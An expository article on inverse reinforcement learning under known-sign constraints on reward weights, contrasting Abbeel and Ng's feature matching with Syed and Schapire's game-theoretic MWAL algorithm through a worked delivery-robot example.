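# Known-sign and monotonicity constraints on reward feature weights

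## Learning from a demonstrator when the reward is unknown

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions, that would explain a demonstrator's behaviour. Its users often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features they can measure, so that only the weights are unknown. With a known-sign constraint, or monotonicity constraint, the designer also specifies whether more of each feature is good or bad, but not how much the feature matters. This knowledge sometimes lets a learner do better than the demonstrator, whereas the standard method, which doesn't use it, aims only to do as well as the demonstrator.

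People use demonstrations because reward functions are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays clear of the kerb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and trades these off without assigning numbers to them. An engineer programming a car needs those numbers, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could supply them, even though they could drive competently.

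Their alternative was to let the machine watch someone do the task. The person or policy it watches is the demonstrator (the "expert" in the original papers), and the machine, which must then choose how to act, is the learner (the "apprentice"). Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project in which researchers inferred a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

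### Policies, value and feature expectations

The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process, which models an agent acting repeatedly in a world that responds partly by chance. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every combination of current state and action. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A reward function R scores each state. A policy π gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

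A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward at step 10 counts for about a third as much as the same reward at step 0. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards, and an optimal policy has the highest value. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward function R and the machine searches for an optimal policy. Here R is unknown, and the learner instead has a set of trajectories, the sequences of states the demonstrator passed through.

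Abbeel and Ng fill part of the gap with an assumption about form. The designer can list k features φ₁, …, φₖ, each a known function of the state with values between 0 and 1, and the true reward is linear in them:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The weights w are unknown constants. How restrictive the linearity assumption is depends on the list of features. With a separate feature for every state–action pair, the linear form can represent every possible reward. A short list may not be able to represent the true reward, and the performance guarantee then weakens in proportion to the largest error the linear form makes in any state.

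Linearity simplifies the value of a policy a great deal:

V(π) = E[Σ γ^t R(sₜ)] = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The weights are the same at every step and in every state, so they factor out of the expectation. This leaves μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(sₜ)], a list of k numbers called the policy's feature expectations. Syed and Schapire called the name somewhat misleading in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), and it is, since each entry is an expected discounted total, not an average. A policy may need an entry for each of millions of states, but its value depends only on these k numbers and the weights. Two policies with the same μ therefore have the same value whatever the weights are. The learner can estimate the demonstrator's μ without knowing the weights by averaging discounted feature totals over the observed trajectories.

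### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a building full of people. Its reward has two features, parcels delivered on time and distance kept from people, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, neither feature expectation can exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The robot can follow any of four policies, and E is the demonstrator's. The last two columns give each policy's value under two possible pairs of weights.

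| Policy | Parcels on time | Distance from people | Value if w = (0.5, 0.5) | Value if w = (−0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | −5.5 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | −6.5 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | −6.0 |
| E (demonstrator) | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |

The robot may also mix policies at random. It tosses a biased coin once at the start and follows whichever policy the coin picks throughout. Expectations are linear, so the feature expectations of a mixed policy are the weighted average of those of its component policies. For example, a coin that picks A with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6 gives (5.4, 6.2). On a graph with parcels along one axis and distance along the other, the mixtures fill the quadrilateral with corners A, B, C and E. The coin toss is optional, because Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, gave a technique that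 converts any mixed policy into a stationary one, which applies the same rule at every step.

### What behaviour leaves open

If the learner watches E and assumes the demonstrator is acting optimally, many weights would explain what it sees. All zeros would, since every policy then scores 0 and E ties for first place. So would any pair summing to −1 whose weight on parcels lies between −0.8 and −0.375, such as (−0.7, −0.3) or, as the table shows, (−0.5, −0.5), along with every positive multiple of such a pair. These rewards differ in how bad they make an on-time parcel compared with a metre of clearance. Watching E for longer would improve the estimate of its feature expectations but would not narrow the set of matching weights.

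This happens because the best policy for given weights w is the one whose feature expectations lie farthest in the direction w within the attainable region. Those feature expectations therefore lie on the edge of the region, and w is perpendicular to the edge at that point, according to the proof in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018). At a corner such as E, w can point in any of a range of directions. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, draw the same kind of set as a cone in the larger space of rewards over all state–action pairs. No direction works for a point inside the region, so the mixture of A and C at (5.4, 6.2) is optimal only when all the weights are zero.

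Arora and Doshi trace the observation to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who identified this degeneracy as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The problem is worse without the linear assumption. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy in any environment is optimal under some reward function, and that any deterministic policy is the only optimal one under some reward function. Excluding the all-zero reward does little to help. Kim and colleagues require the rewards of all state–action pairs to be non-negative and to sum to one, but this still allows a reward that is the same for every pair, under which all behaviour is equally good.

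Researchers have proposed various rules for choosing one reward from the many that fit the demonstrations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) covers rules that separate the demonstrator from other policies by a wide margin and rules that prefer the least committal explanation of the data. Such rules select a single reward but do not ensure that it is the true one, so they do not help a learner that needs the true weights.

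### Matching the demonstrator

When the learner cannot tell which weights w are right, Abbeel and Ng have it look for a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator under all of them. This is easier than recovering the true weights. Since a policy's value is w·μ, any policy whose feature expectations μ are close to the demonstrator's will do.

The proof takes one line. Let w be any list of weights, of either sign, whose Euclidean length ‖w‖ is at most 1; such lists fill a ball around zero. (Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, which puts the true weights inside this ball.) Let the learner's policy π have feature expectations within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ_E. Then

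|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1·ε = ε

The first step is to apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. Feature matching means finding a policy whose expected features are close to the demonstrator's.

1. Start from an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights in the ball under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, t.
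3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute an optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

When the delivery robot's search starts from A, it needs only two new policies. The weights that most favour E over A are about (−0.86, 0.51), with a margin of 5.83, and the best policy under them is C. The weights that most favour E over both A and C are about (−0.76, −0.65), and the margin shrinks to 1.84, which is the distance from E to the nearest mixture of A and C. Under these weights E scores −6.3, A and C score −8.1 and B scores −9.1, so the learner adds E. Because no weights can separate E from itself, the margin then falls to zero and the search ends.

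The nearest mixture of A and C, though, at (5.4, 6.2), delivers more parcels on time than E and keeps further from people. The learner had this better policy, but it treated the policy's distance from E as an error and kept going until the error was gone.

To finish, the learner mixes the policies on its list to come as close as possible to μ_E, which here means following E. Abbeel and Ng also allow a person to inspect the list and pick a policy, and they show that the person need examine at most k + 1 policies. The guarantee for the list is weaker but can be more useful in practice. For any true weights in the ball, at least one policy on the list does no worse than the demonstrator minus ε. A person who can recognise good delivery might well choose A or C, but not B, which never gets onto the list in this run. Any improvement on E would come from the person's judgement, not from the algorithm.

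As a method of imitation this works well. The number of rounds it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. For the demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng prove that

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · ln(2k/δ)

trajectories are enough to come within ε of the demonstrator with probability at least 1 − δ. For the robot, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, that makes about 1,750, a pessimistic figure. They also tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each, and there a few trajectories brought the learner close to the demonstrator's performance, far fewer than rival methods of direct imitation needed. That demonstrator was optimal, so there was nothing better for the learner to miss. The true weights in the test were also all zero or positive, a fact the learner was in no position to use, since it searched the whole ball.

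### Nearly as good and nearly as bad

The absolute value in |w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ε bounds the learner's performance from above as well as from below. As Syed and Schapire write, the learner will do almost as well as the demonstrator, "but also almost as badly". If the robot's owners care equally about punctuality and clearance, E is worth 4.5 to them and B is worth 6.5, and a learner that matches E's features perfectly also gets 4.5. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, feature matching reproduced both a driver who tried to hit other cars and one who avoided them.

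A better search method would not help, because the problem is the set of weights the learner considers possible. That set is a ball, so it contains −w whenever it contains w. Any policy whose feature expectations differ from the demonstrator's does better than the demonstrator under some w in the ball and worse by the same amount under −w, and the learner has no reason to think w is more likely. For example, B exceeds E by 2 on each feature, so it is better by 2 under (0.5, 0.5) and worse by 2 under (−0.5, −0.5). A learner that must never do worse than the demonstrator, for any weights in the ball, therefore has to match the demonstrator's feature expectations exactly.

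Choosing E over B looks absurd to most people, because B does better on both features and they know that late parcels and near-collisions are bad. The learner can't get this knowledge from the demonstrations. If it assumes the demonstrator is optimal, it must conclude the opposite, because every non-zero pair of weights that makes E the best policy is negative in both entries. Every such pair also makes B worse than E, since B is worse exactly when the two weights sum to less than zero. To justify preferring B without knowing the weights, the designer needs prior knowledge that rules out all of these pairs.

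## What it means to know the sign of a feature's weight

Knowing that on-time parcels and distance from people are both good rules out every non-zero pair of weights that made E look like the robot's best policy. Syed and Schapire turned this kind of knowledge into a constraint on the weights.

### The definition

The designer first recodes the features so that more of each one is better. On-time parcels need no change, but a count of collisions has to become its negative, or a feature that is higher when there is no collision. The assumption is then that the true weights satisfy

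wᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and w₁ + … + wₖ = 1

A reward that meets both conditions is admissible. For the delivery robot, the admissible weights are the pairs (p, 1 − p) with p between 0 and 1. They range from (0, 1), where only clearance counts, to (1, 0), where only parcels count.

All the prior knowledge is in the inequality w ≥ 0. In Syed and Schapire's words, a larger value of a feature means a larger reward "other things being equal". A weight may be zero, so a designer who fixes a feature's sign hasn't claimed that the feature matters. The requirement that the weights sum to 1 only sets the scale, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies. The designer can therefore divide any non-negative weights by their total, unless they are all zero. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's ball, the admissible set never contains both w and −w, since the entries of −w would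 sum to −1.

An equivalent statement doesn't mention weights. If outcome s is at least as high as outcome s′ on every feature, then s is at least as rewarding. To see why, subtract one reward from the other:

R(s) − R(s′) = Σ wᵢ (φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(s′))

Every term is the product of two nonnegative numbers, so the sum is nonnegative. For the converse, take a linear reward that obeys the rule and compare two outcomes that differ only in feature i. Their rewards differ by wᵢ times the difference in that feature, so the rule holds only if wᵢ ≥ 0. This argument needs outcomes, perhaps hypothetical ones, that differ in only one feature. If two features always rose and fell by equal amounts, weights of 1 and −0.4 would still give a reward that rises with both.

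The same holds for policies. One policy dominates another if its feature expectations are at least as high on every feature and higher on at least one. It is then at least as good under every admissible reward. Conversely, a policy that is at least as good under every admissible reward must be at least as high on each feature, because one admissible reward puts all its weight on that feature. B dominates E, and its advantage is 2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 for any p. A gains 5 over E on parcels and loses 3 on clearance, for a difference of 8p − 3, so A is better only when p exceeds 0.375. The signs don't determine whether A or E is better because they leave open the ratio between the two weights.

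### Assumptions that are easy to confuse with it

Several other kinds of prior knowledge sound similar. The table compares them on the question of whether B is better than E.

| What the designer knows | For the robot | Is B certain to beat E? |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0, summing to one | Yes |
| Order | w₂ ≥ w₁ | No, it fails at (−0.5, −0.5) |
| Sizes | w = (0.3, 0.7) | Yes |
| Relevance | both weights differ from zero | No |
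| A norm bound | w₁² + w₂² ≤ 1 | No |
| Monotone but not linear | the reward rises with each feature | Not always |

Once the signs are known, knowing the order of the weights would cut the robot's range of p in half. The order alone allows both weights to be negative. Knowing both the signs and the sizes determines the weights completely. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, a 2025 paper, a language model takes a request such as driving fast without leaving the track and proposes a full set of weights, including their signs and sizes, which it then revises based on how the trained agent performs.

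Knowing that a feature matters is weaker than knowing the sign of its weight. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model reads an instruction and a demonstration and marks which parts of the state matter, and training then pushes the learned reward to ignore the rest. A designer who learns this way that clearance matters still doesn't know whether more clearance is better or worse.

Researchers who want to assume little usually bound the norm (length) of the weight vector. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for its statistical guarantees, and so does *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), in which a robot finds the features that a person's teaching left unclear and asks about them. Such a bound limits how large the weights can be but doesn't constrain the vector's direction.

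A reward can be monotone in its features without being linear in them, so monotonicity is a broader claim than knowing the signs of the weights in a linear reward. According to classical results cited in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026), neural networks with non-negative weights and monotone activations can approximate any monotone function. There are also practical reasons to use something other than a weighted average. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) combine several reward scores so that a change in a low score counts for more than the same change in a high one. Their models were more helpful and less harmful than models they trained on plain averages.

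If a reward is monotone in its features but not linear, the designer can rank single outcomes by dominance but can't rank policies by their feature expectations. Suppose the robot's reward at each step is the smaller of its two features, which is monotone. One policy keeps both features at 0.5. Another tosses a fair coin at every step and gets either (1, 0) or (0, 1). With γ = 0.9, both policies have feature expectations of (5, 5), but the steady policy is worth 5 and the coin-tossing one is worth 0. A slightly improved coin-tossing policy would have higher expectations than the steady policy on both features and still be worth far less.

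### Counting features as a measure of ignorance

Syed and colleagues call the features basis reward functions, because each could be the whole reward. An admissible reward is a weighted average of k basis rewards, and they treat k as a measure of how much the learner knows. With k = 1, the only weight must equal 1, so the learner knows the true reward and the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. At the other extreme, the designer gives each state–action pair its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. A policy's feature expectations are then its expected discounted visits to each pair, and the learner knows "essentially nothing about which policies are better than others".

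In this extreme case, knowing that the weights are non-negative no longer helps. Every policy has the same total of discounted visits, 1/(1 − γ), so a policy that visits one pair more must visit another less, and no policy can dominate any other. The constraint also doesn't exclude any preference between policies, because adding a large enough constant to every pair's reward makes all the rewards non-negative and raises the value of every policy by the same amount.

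The number of features, k, is only a rough measure of the learner's uncertainty about the reward, because the spread of the candidate rewards matters more than their number. If the two features are parcels and clearance, the learner can tell that B is better than E, but if they are parcels and minus parcels, it can't tell whether parcels are good. Adding a third feature that is the average of the first two changes nothing, since every reward it allows was already admissible.

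A designer can avoid claiming a sign by listing both a feature and its negative, as with parcels and minus parcels. If φ₁ and −φ₁ have weights a and b, the net weight on φ₁ is a − b, which can be positive or negative. Doing this for every feature at most doubles the list. Syed and Schapire also add a feature that is always zero, so that the new list covers every reward in Abbeel and Ng's framework, where the absolute values of the weights sum to at most one. For instance, −0.3φ₁ + 0.2φ₂ becomes a weight of 0.3 on −φ₁, 0.2 on φ₂ and the leftover 0.5 on the zero feature. Syed and Schapire advise including both versions of a feature when its relation to the reward is uncertain, though doing so for every feature returns the learner to mimicking the demonstrator.

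### Zero points, units and episodes that end

Coding a feature can involve choosing its minimum and range as well as its sign. Syed and Schapire's driving simulator has three features, all coded so that higher values are better. The collision feature is 0 during contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise, the off-road feature is 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise, and the speed feature is 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three possible speeds.

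In a task that never ends, adding a constant b to a feature doesn't affect a comparison with the demonstrator, because it raises every policy's total by b/(1 − γ), including the demonstrator's. Without a demonstrator, the constant can matter a lot. Syed and Schapire also run their method with no demonstrations, so the learner looks for the policy whose lowest feature total is as high as possible. The speed feature never falls below 1/2 and the other two never rise above it, so the lowest total always belongs to collisions or grass. Their learner drove at medium speed and hit nothing. If the speed feature had run from 0 to 1/2 instead, slow driving would have given speed the lowest total, and accepting some collisions to go faster could have been worthwhile.

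Units matter even with a demonstrator. Suppose the robot's learner picks the policy that maximizes the smaller of its improvements over E on the two features. That policy is B, which improves both by 2. If the designer switches to a scale that halves the clearance values, B improves on E by (2, 1) and C by (−1, 2). The best choice is then a mixture that follows B with probability 0.75 and C with probability 0.25, which improves each feature by 1.25. The signs of the weights are the same, but by choosing the scale the designer has made a decision about the trade-off, probably without meaning to.

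Episodes that can end early are the most treacherous case. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work through a grid of two rows and three columns. The top-left cell ends the episode, the cell next to it is grey, and the rest are white. The reward has one weight for white cells and one for grey. The policy they study heads for the top-left cell, and from the top-right corner it takes the long way round to avoid the grey one. For this detour to be optimal with γ = 0.9, the weights must satisfy

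w_white ≤ 0 and w_grey ≤ (1 + γ² + γ³) w_white = 2.539 w_white

Both weights are negative or zero, even though white cells are not bad in themselves. If white cells had a positive weight, the agent would do best to stay on the grid and keep collecting reward. An all-negative reward gives it an incentive to finish.

Adding the same constant to every cell's reward can undo this. Suppose white cells have a reward of −1 and the grey cell −3. From the top-right corner, the detour is worth −4.10, the direct route −4.51, and bumping into a wall forever −10. If we add 2 to every reward, white cells have a reward of 1 and the grey cell −1. The detour is then worth 4.10 and bumping into the wall forever is worth 10, so the agent never reaches the goal.

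The same could happen to the delivery robot if docking ended its shift. If a designer codes lateness and closeness to people as penalties between −1 and 0, every admissible reward is zero or less at every step, and a robot that docks immediately gets the best possible score. If the designer instead codes punctuality and clearance as merits between 0 and 1, each extra step can only add to the total, and the robot never has a reason to dock. Both codings express the same signs. A designer with a view on how long an episode should last does better to add a separate feature for it, such as −1 for every step before the end.

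### Where the signs come from

The designer usually supplies the signs, often while doing other design work. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start from a task description and ask why each objective matters until they reach fundamental ones, such as minimising trip time. They then find a measurable quantity for each objective, choose an easy-to-measure subset of these quantities that covers their causes, and fit the weights. Each fundamental objective already has a direction ("minimise cost"), which determines the sign of the weight.

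To fit the weights, Shi and Knox keep a region of possible weight vectors and shrink it. Each step presents two made-up trajectories whose difference defines a plane through the region, and the person's choice between them removes one side. The search starts from the positive unit hypercube, which contains all weight vectors with entries between 0 and 1. They note that this restricts the weights to w ≥ 0 and assumes that larger values of every quantity are preferred. A designer can easily break this assumption by accident. The quantities they list for a driving task include trip duration, trip cost and peak acceleration, which are better when smaller, so a designer has to flip the sign of each before the search begins. If a designer needs negative weights, Shi and Knox advise starting from entries between −1 and 1 instead.

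Other recent methods similarly enforce the signs in how they compute the weights. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) learns the weights of a robot's costs and constrains each update to keep every weight above zero. *VRM* (2026), a reward model for language-model answers, gives the weights of its objectives a Dirichlet prior. Every draw from this probability distribution is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, so it is admissible in Syed and Schapire's sense.

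People also reveal the signs of weights when they talk. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one steered a robot to collect objects and the other, who could see what the objects were worth, sent messages. Colour determined whether an object was good or bad, and shape determined by how much. Their learner splits each message into a sentiment and the features it concerns. "I think Yellow is bad" becomes a sentiment of −16 on the yellow feature, and a regression turns many such scores into weights. About a third of episodes contained descriptive messages of this kind, while 63% contained praise or criticism of what the robot had just done. Praise and criticism apply to every feature of that behaviour at once, so they are much less informative about any single sign. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory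 Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, learn from comparative remarks instead. These may not reveal a sign, because someone who asks a robot to go slower may only mean slower than its current speed.

A robot can also learn a feature's sign by asking people questions. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) show a person two ways of driving and ask which is better and which feature was most responsible. The person's choice of feature shows that it matters, and their choice of drive shows its direction. If they prefer the faster car and name speed, speed is probably good. Users chose between drives more consistently when they were also asked about features. Basu and colleagues set some signs beforehand too, by discarding candidate rewards that encouraged crashing. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), people are asked for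 their preferences feature by feature, and the learner also draws conclusions from which features they choose to mention.

Language models are the newest source. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, feed a model a sentence such as "The impact of smoking on recurrence is" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. If "positive" is three times as likely, the score is ln 3, about 1.1. The average score over many phrasings sets the centre of a prior for that feature's coefficient, and the spread sets its width. On 15 datasets with unrepresentative training data, these priors recovered on average 42% of the performance lost. Because the score mixes confidence with effect size, a model that is very sure of a tiny positive effect gives it a large coefficient, so the sign is more trustworthy than the size.

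It is hard to tell how much of the sign knowledge comes from the model. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), the prompts already stated the expected signs of the main coefficients, and the researchers acknowledge that the direction in their priors "is partly ours". Both studies also concern prediction, where the sign is a question of fact, such as whether smoking raises the chance of recurrence. The sign of a reward weight depends instead on what someone wants.

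*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) is closer to reward design. Language models propose the features and their plausible ranges without assuming their signs. The weights come from choices between pairs of imagined outcomes that differ in at most two features. When a pair differs in only one, the choice in effect gives the sign of that feature's weight. Asking for the sign is sensible because a feature's name may not indicate it. In the paper's pandemic task, one true reward trades the strictness of lockdown rules off against infections, while the other encourages strict rules even when infections are low.

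In one experiment, a language model wrote the whole reward function from a detailed description, and the result was scored by how well it ranked trajectories, with 1 for perfect agreement. On a traffic task where the true reward was just average speed, the model scored 1.00. On an insulin task that prioritised reducing health risks, it scored 0.21, against 0.84 when a language model used the same description to choose between imagined outcomes. This is consistent with language models being better at identifying the sign of a feature's weight than its size, although the experiment did not test signs separately.

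## Choosing a policy against the worst admissible reward

Knowing the signs tells the robot's learner that B is better than E but not whether A is. The learner still has to settle on one policy. Syed and Schapire have it judge each policy by its improvement over the demonstrator under whichever admissible reward makes that improvement smallest, and choose the policy that comes out best:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

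Here ψ is any mixed policy and w any admissible list of weights. The papers call v* the game value. A learner that follows the best ψ beats the demonstrator by at least v* under every admissible reward.

The formula describes a two-player zero-sum game. The learner picks a policy to maximize the learner's value minus the demonstrator's, and an adversary picks the weights to minimize that difference. Syed and Schapire include the adversary because the true weights are unknown, not because the designer faces a real opponent.

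### The adversary needs only one feature

Once the learner has fixed ψ, the payoff is a weighted average of the learner's gains over the demonstrator on the k features. A weighted average can't be lower than the smallest gain, so the adversary can minimize the payoff by putting all its weight on the feature where the learner gains least. This let Syed and colleagues drop the weights from the formula and write v* as the largest possible value of the smallest gain. For the robot, the gains over E are as follows.

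| Policy | Gain on parcels | Gain on clearance | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −3 | −3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B has the largest worst-case gain, 2, and no mixture of A, B and C can do better. Under weights of (0.5, 0.5), A gains 1, B gains 2 and C gains 1.5, so any mixture gains at most 2, and its worst-case gain is also at most 2.

That check relied on John von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which the value of any such game is the same whichever player commits first. The formula makes the learner commit to a policy first, but this gives the adversary no advantage. If the adversary commits first instead, it can choose (0.5, 0.5), and the learner's best reply is B, for a gain of 2 again.

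Syed and Schapire use the minimax theorem to show that v* is never negative. The learner would gain 0 by copying the demonstrator, but it may not be able to do so, because the demonstrator may act at random and their mixed policies combine only deterministic policies, which take a fixed action in each state. They therefore let the adversary go first. Every reward has an optimal deterministic policy, which does at least as well as the demonstrator, so the learner can always reply with a gain of zero or more. By the theorem, it can also guarantee this when it goes first. v* is above zero only if some policy strictly dominates the demonstrator's.

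### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

The textbook way to solve a zero-sum game is to write out a matrix of payoffs and solve a linear program. Here the matrix has a row for each feature and a column for each deterministic policy, and there are far too many policies. A grid of 128 by 128 cells with four possible moves has 4^16384 of them, a number with nearly 10,000 digits. Syed and Schapire instead adapted a method from Freund and Schapire's *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), which never writes the matrix down. They named the result MWAL, for Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning. (A later version replaces the matrix with a much smaller linear program.)

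The algorithm starts with the decision process, the features and an estimate of the demonstrator's feature expectations. The designer chooses the number of rounds, T.

1. Set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)). This number, a little below 1, controls how far the weights move in a round. With more rounds, β is closer to 1 and the moves are smaller.
2. Give every feature a weight of 1.
3. Divide the weights by their total, so that they sum to one.
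4. Find an optimal policy π for the reward with these weights.
5. Compute the policy's feature expectations and give each feature i the score gᵢ = ((1 − γ)(μᵢ(π) − μ_E,ᵢ) + 2)/4.
6. Multiply each weight by β raised to the power gᵢ, and return to step 3 until T rounds are complete.
7. Return the mixed policy that follows each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

The score in step 5 is the learner's gain over the demonstrator on a feature, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 (features here may range from −1 to 1). A score of 1/2 means that the two tie. Step 6 shrinks the weight of every feature with a positive score, and shrinks it more when the score is higher. When step 3 rescales the weights, the features on which the learner did worst get a larger share, so the next policy has to take more account of them.

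The demonstrator affects only the scores. Step 4 solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the demonstrator's performance doesn't change which policy is optimal for given weights. In the robot's game against E, the algorithm starts with equal weights and picks B. B gains 2 on both features, so both weights shrink by the same factor and stay equal, and the algorithm picks B again in every round.

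### Why the average policy is good

Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, give a short proof that the mixed policy ψ comes close to v*. Let w_t be the weights in round t and π_t the policy that step 4 finds for them. Then

v* ≤ average over t of w_t·(μ(π_t) − μ_E) ≤ min over w of w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E) + error

The first inequality holds because π_t is the best reply to w_t, and by the minimax theorem the best reply to any weights gains at least v*. The second holds because the weight updates have no regret, meaning that over many rounds they keep the learner's average gain almost as low as the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight would have. The average of the policies' feature expectations is μ(ψ), so the right-hand side is the mixed policy's worst-case gain plus an error that shrinks in proportion to √(ln k / T).

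The logarithm comes from the equal starting weights. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, proves the no-regret property by tracking the relative entropy between the current weights and the best fixed weights, which measures how far apart they are. It decreases in any round where the current weights do clearly worse than the best fixed ones. Since relative entropy can't fall below zero and starts at no more than ln k when the weights are equal, this can happen only a limited number of times.

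### The guarantee and its error terms

Syed and Schapire's theorem says that the mixed policy ψ satisfies

V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ if the algorithm runs for enough rounds, T, and has enough demonstrated trajectories, m:

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²) and m ≥ (2 / (ε′(1 − γ))²) · ln(2k/δ)

The bound is only a lower bound on the learner's performance, so the learner may do much better than the demonstrator. MWAL's number of rounds is proportional to ln k, where k is the number of features, while Abbeel and Ng's bound for feature matching is proportional to k ln k. Going from two features to a thousand multiplies MWAL's rounds by only about ten. The number of trajectories also grows logarithmically, but with a larger constant than Abbeel and Ng's, so by these formulas MWAL needs fewer trajectories only when there are more than nine features. Syed and Schapire don't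 count needing fewer trajectories as an advantage of their algorithm, since they believe the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's.

The quantity ε′ is a third of what remains of ε after subtracting four kinds of approximation error.

| Error | Source | Amount subtracted from ε |
|---|---|---|
| ε_P | The policy in step 4 is only nearly optimal | ε_P |
| ε_F | Step 5 estimates the feature expectations | 2ε_F |
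| ε_H | The demonstrations stop after H steps | 2ε_H |
| ε_R | No admissible reward matches the true one exactly | 2ε_R/(1 − γ) |

The designer can control the first three. With γ = 0.9, for example, demonstrations of about 70 steps bring ε_H down to 0.01. The last is harder to control because it accumulates over the whole run, and neither more rounds nor more demonstrations reduce it. If the closest admissible reward differs from the true reward by as much as 0.05 in some state, the amount subtracted is 2 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 1, which would cancel half of the robot's guaranteed gain.

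The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities. When it doesn't, Syed and Schapire estimate them from the demonstrations, keep the estimates only for state–action pairs that the demonstrator visited often, and send every other pair to a "dead state". With enough trajectories, this adds an error on the order of ε. But the number of trajectories required grows with the cube of the number of states, and the learner can improve little on the demonstrator by doing things the demonstrator rarely did.

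Step 4 takes the most computation, since the learner must solve a whole decision process in every round. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, call this the main practical limitation of both MWAL and Abbeel and Ng's method. In each round, they instead make one small improvement to the policy and one small adjustment to the weights. They prove that the average shortfall still shrinks as the learner gains experience, apart from an error that depends on the number of demonstrations. On simulated control tasks, a neural-network version performed about as well as GAIL, a widely used imitation method.

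In another version of the game, each feature is a complete candidate reward. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that is shown one correct answer to each question, as when developers fine-tune language models on example answers. A question may have millions of correct answers, but the learner needs to give only one. It has a finite list of candidate rules for what counts as correct, one of which is true. In Syed and Schapire's terms, each rule is a feature, k is the length of the list, and the adversary picks a rule by putting all its weight on one feature.

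The algorithm gives each rule a weight, and the learner gives the answer whose supporting rules have the greatest total weight. When the demonstrated answer arrives, the learner discards every rule that marks it wrong and doubles the weight of each remaining rule that marks the learner's own answer wrong. These updates never raise the total weight, which starts at k. If the true rule marks M of the learner's answers wrong, its weight is 2^M, so M is at most log₂ k. Joshi and colleagues go through the data once, while MWAL makes many passes. With a demonstrator who is always right, the number of examples their algorithm needs grows as 1/ε, while for MWAL it grows as 1/ε². They aim to do nearly as well as the demonstrator, with no allowance for a positive v*.

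### Working without a demonstrator

If there are no demonstrations, the designer can set μ_E to zero and run the same algorithm. The learner then maximizes its lowest feature total, which gives a policy Syed calls "maximally conservative". In this case, v* is the policy's guaranteed value rather than its guaranteed gain over an expert.

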